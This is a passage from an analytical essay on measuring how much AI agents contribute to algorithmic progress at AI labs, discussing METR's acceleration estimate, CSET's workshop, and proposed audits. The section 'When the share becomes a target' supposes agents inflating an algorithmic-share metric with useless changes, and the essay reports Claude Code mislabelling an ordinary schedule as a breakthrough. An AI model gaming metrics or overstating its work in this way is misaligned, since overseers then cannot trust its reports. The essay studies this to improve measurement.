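The invented patch from the first section shows why none of these is an algorithmic share. The patch has five edits and 29 changed lines in both cases, but its gain comes from a setting and a repair in case A and mostly from an unfamiliar normalisation step in case B.

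| Measure | What the invented patch would add |
|---|---|
| AI-led work (Anthropic) | One night's work, if the raters agree that the agent led it |
| Code written by AI (The Next Web) | 29 lines |
| Experiments (OpenAI) | Every run the agent made that night |
| End-to-end speed (Google) | Nothing visible, unless many such patches shorten the whole process |
| Capability index (OpenAI) | Nothing, unless the patch improves a model that the company tests |

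The first three measures would each have the same value in cases A and B. The last two could differ only if one version of the patch were more useful in large models, and even then they would not show which edit was responsible.

### When the share becomes a target

If a company or regulator rewarded a high algorithmic share, agents could raise it without improving anything. In AI4AI-Bench, 122 of 263 submissions change how the model learns. If the agents behind the other 141 had each added a loss term multiplied by 0.000001, the share would have risen from 46% to 100%, and the trained models would have been practically the same. If any change that needs new code counted as algorithmic, an agent could replace a fixed learning rate with a function that always returns the same number. If submissions were scored by their distance from known methods, an agent could raise its score by swapping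 a standard component for an odd one.

An ablation would identify the useless additions, but the share would still be easy to manipulate. An agent that makes four helpful changes to the method and six to the settings has a share of 40%. If it skips the settings changes, its share rises to 100% but its model gets worse. The number of helpful method changes is four in both cases, which makes it a better target than the share.

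A low algorithmic share is also sometimes the right outcome. In Lv and colleagues' study of route planning, reducing the solver's population from 300 to 100 worked as well on new problems as anything the agents built. An ideal agent would have made only that change, and its algorithmic share would have been zero.

A company may prefer to report a large share of AI-led work to appeal to investors, or a small one to avoid regulation, and borderline cases such as schedules give it room to choose. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor its measurements. That would be a useful check on ratings by its own models, since Claude Code has mislabelled an ordinary cosine schedule as a creative breakthrough.

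### Two readings of the same progress

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in laboratories as evidence that fully automated research is coming, possibly with a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

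The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR also concluded that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

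When the rate of progress doubles, AI may be responsible for only part of the increase. Suppose the rate rises from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for between half and all of the difference. Without AI, the rate would then be between 1 and 1.5, so AI multiplies it by between 1.33 and 2. This is compatible with Anthropic's judgment in its August risk report, as described by Benzinga, that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

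Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, the acceleration could have come from faster engineering and better-chosen experiments, with agents inventing very little, so a low algorithmic share may not be reassuring.

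Google's October finding and the agents' failure to match a hidden method in InnovationEval support the more modest reading. METR's August note *How much has discovery accelerated?* also found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. METR called this something of a puzzle. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported advances on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little compute, and AI companies had announced many efficiencies found by their own tools. Companies may be keeping their best methods private, which would make progress look slow in the public record, or the announced gains may be narrow. OpenAI's matrix multiplication result came after the note, but it concerns an exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, so it won't necessarily make training cheaper.

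For now, there is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up development at Anthropic, but weak evidence that new methods found by agents are the reason. Benchmarks may not settle the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The most useful missing evidence would be a list of the agent-found methods that laboratories adopt in their large training runs. For each method, the laboratory would note who proposed it, how much it helped at several model sizes against a retuned baseline, and whether the next run still used it. If agents are driving algorithmic progress, the list should get longer with each model, and the gains should hold at scale. If they mainly speed up engineering, progress could accelerate while the list stayed short.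 A long list without acceleration would suggest that compute or human review had begun to limit progress.

Laboratories have commercial reasons not to publish such a list. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But an auditor could publish only the number of adopted methods and the total compute they saved, and competitors would learn little from this about how the methods work. The auditor would also need to know how much the laboratory's training compute had grown, because a larger run raises capability without any new method and can make an old method look better than it did in smaller runs.
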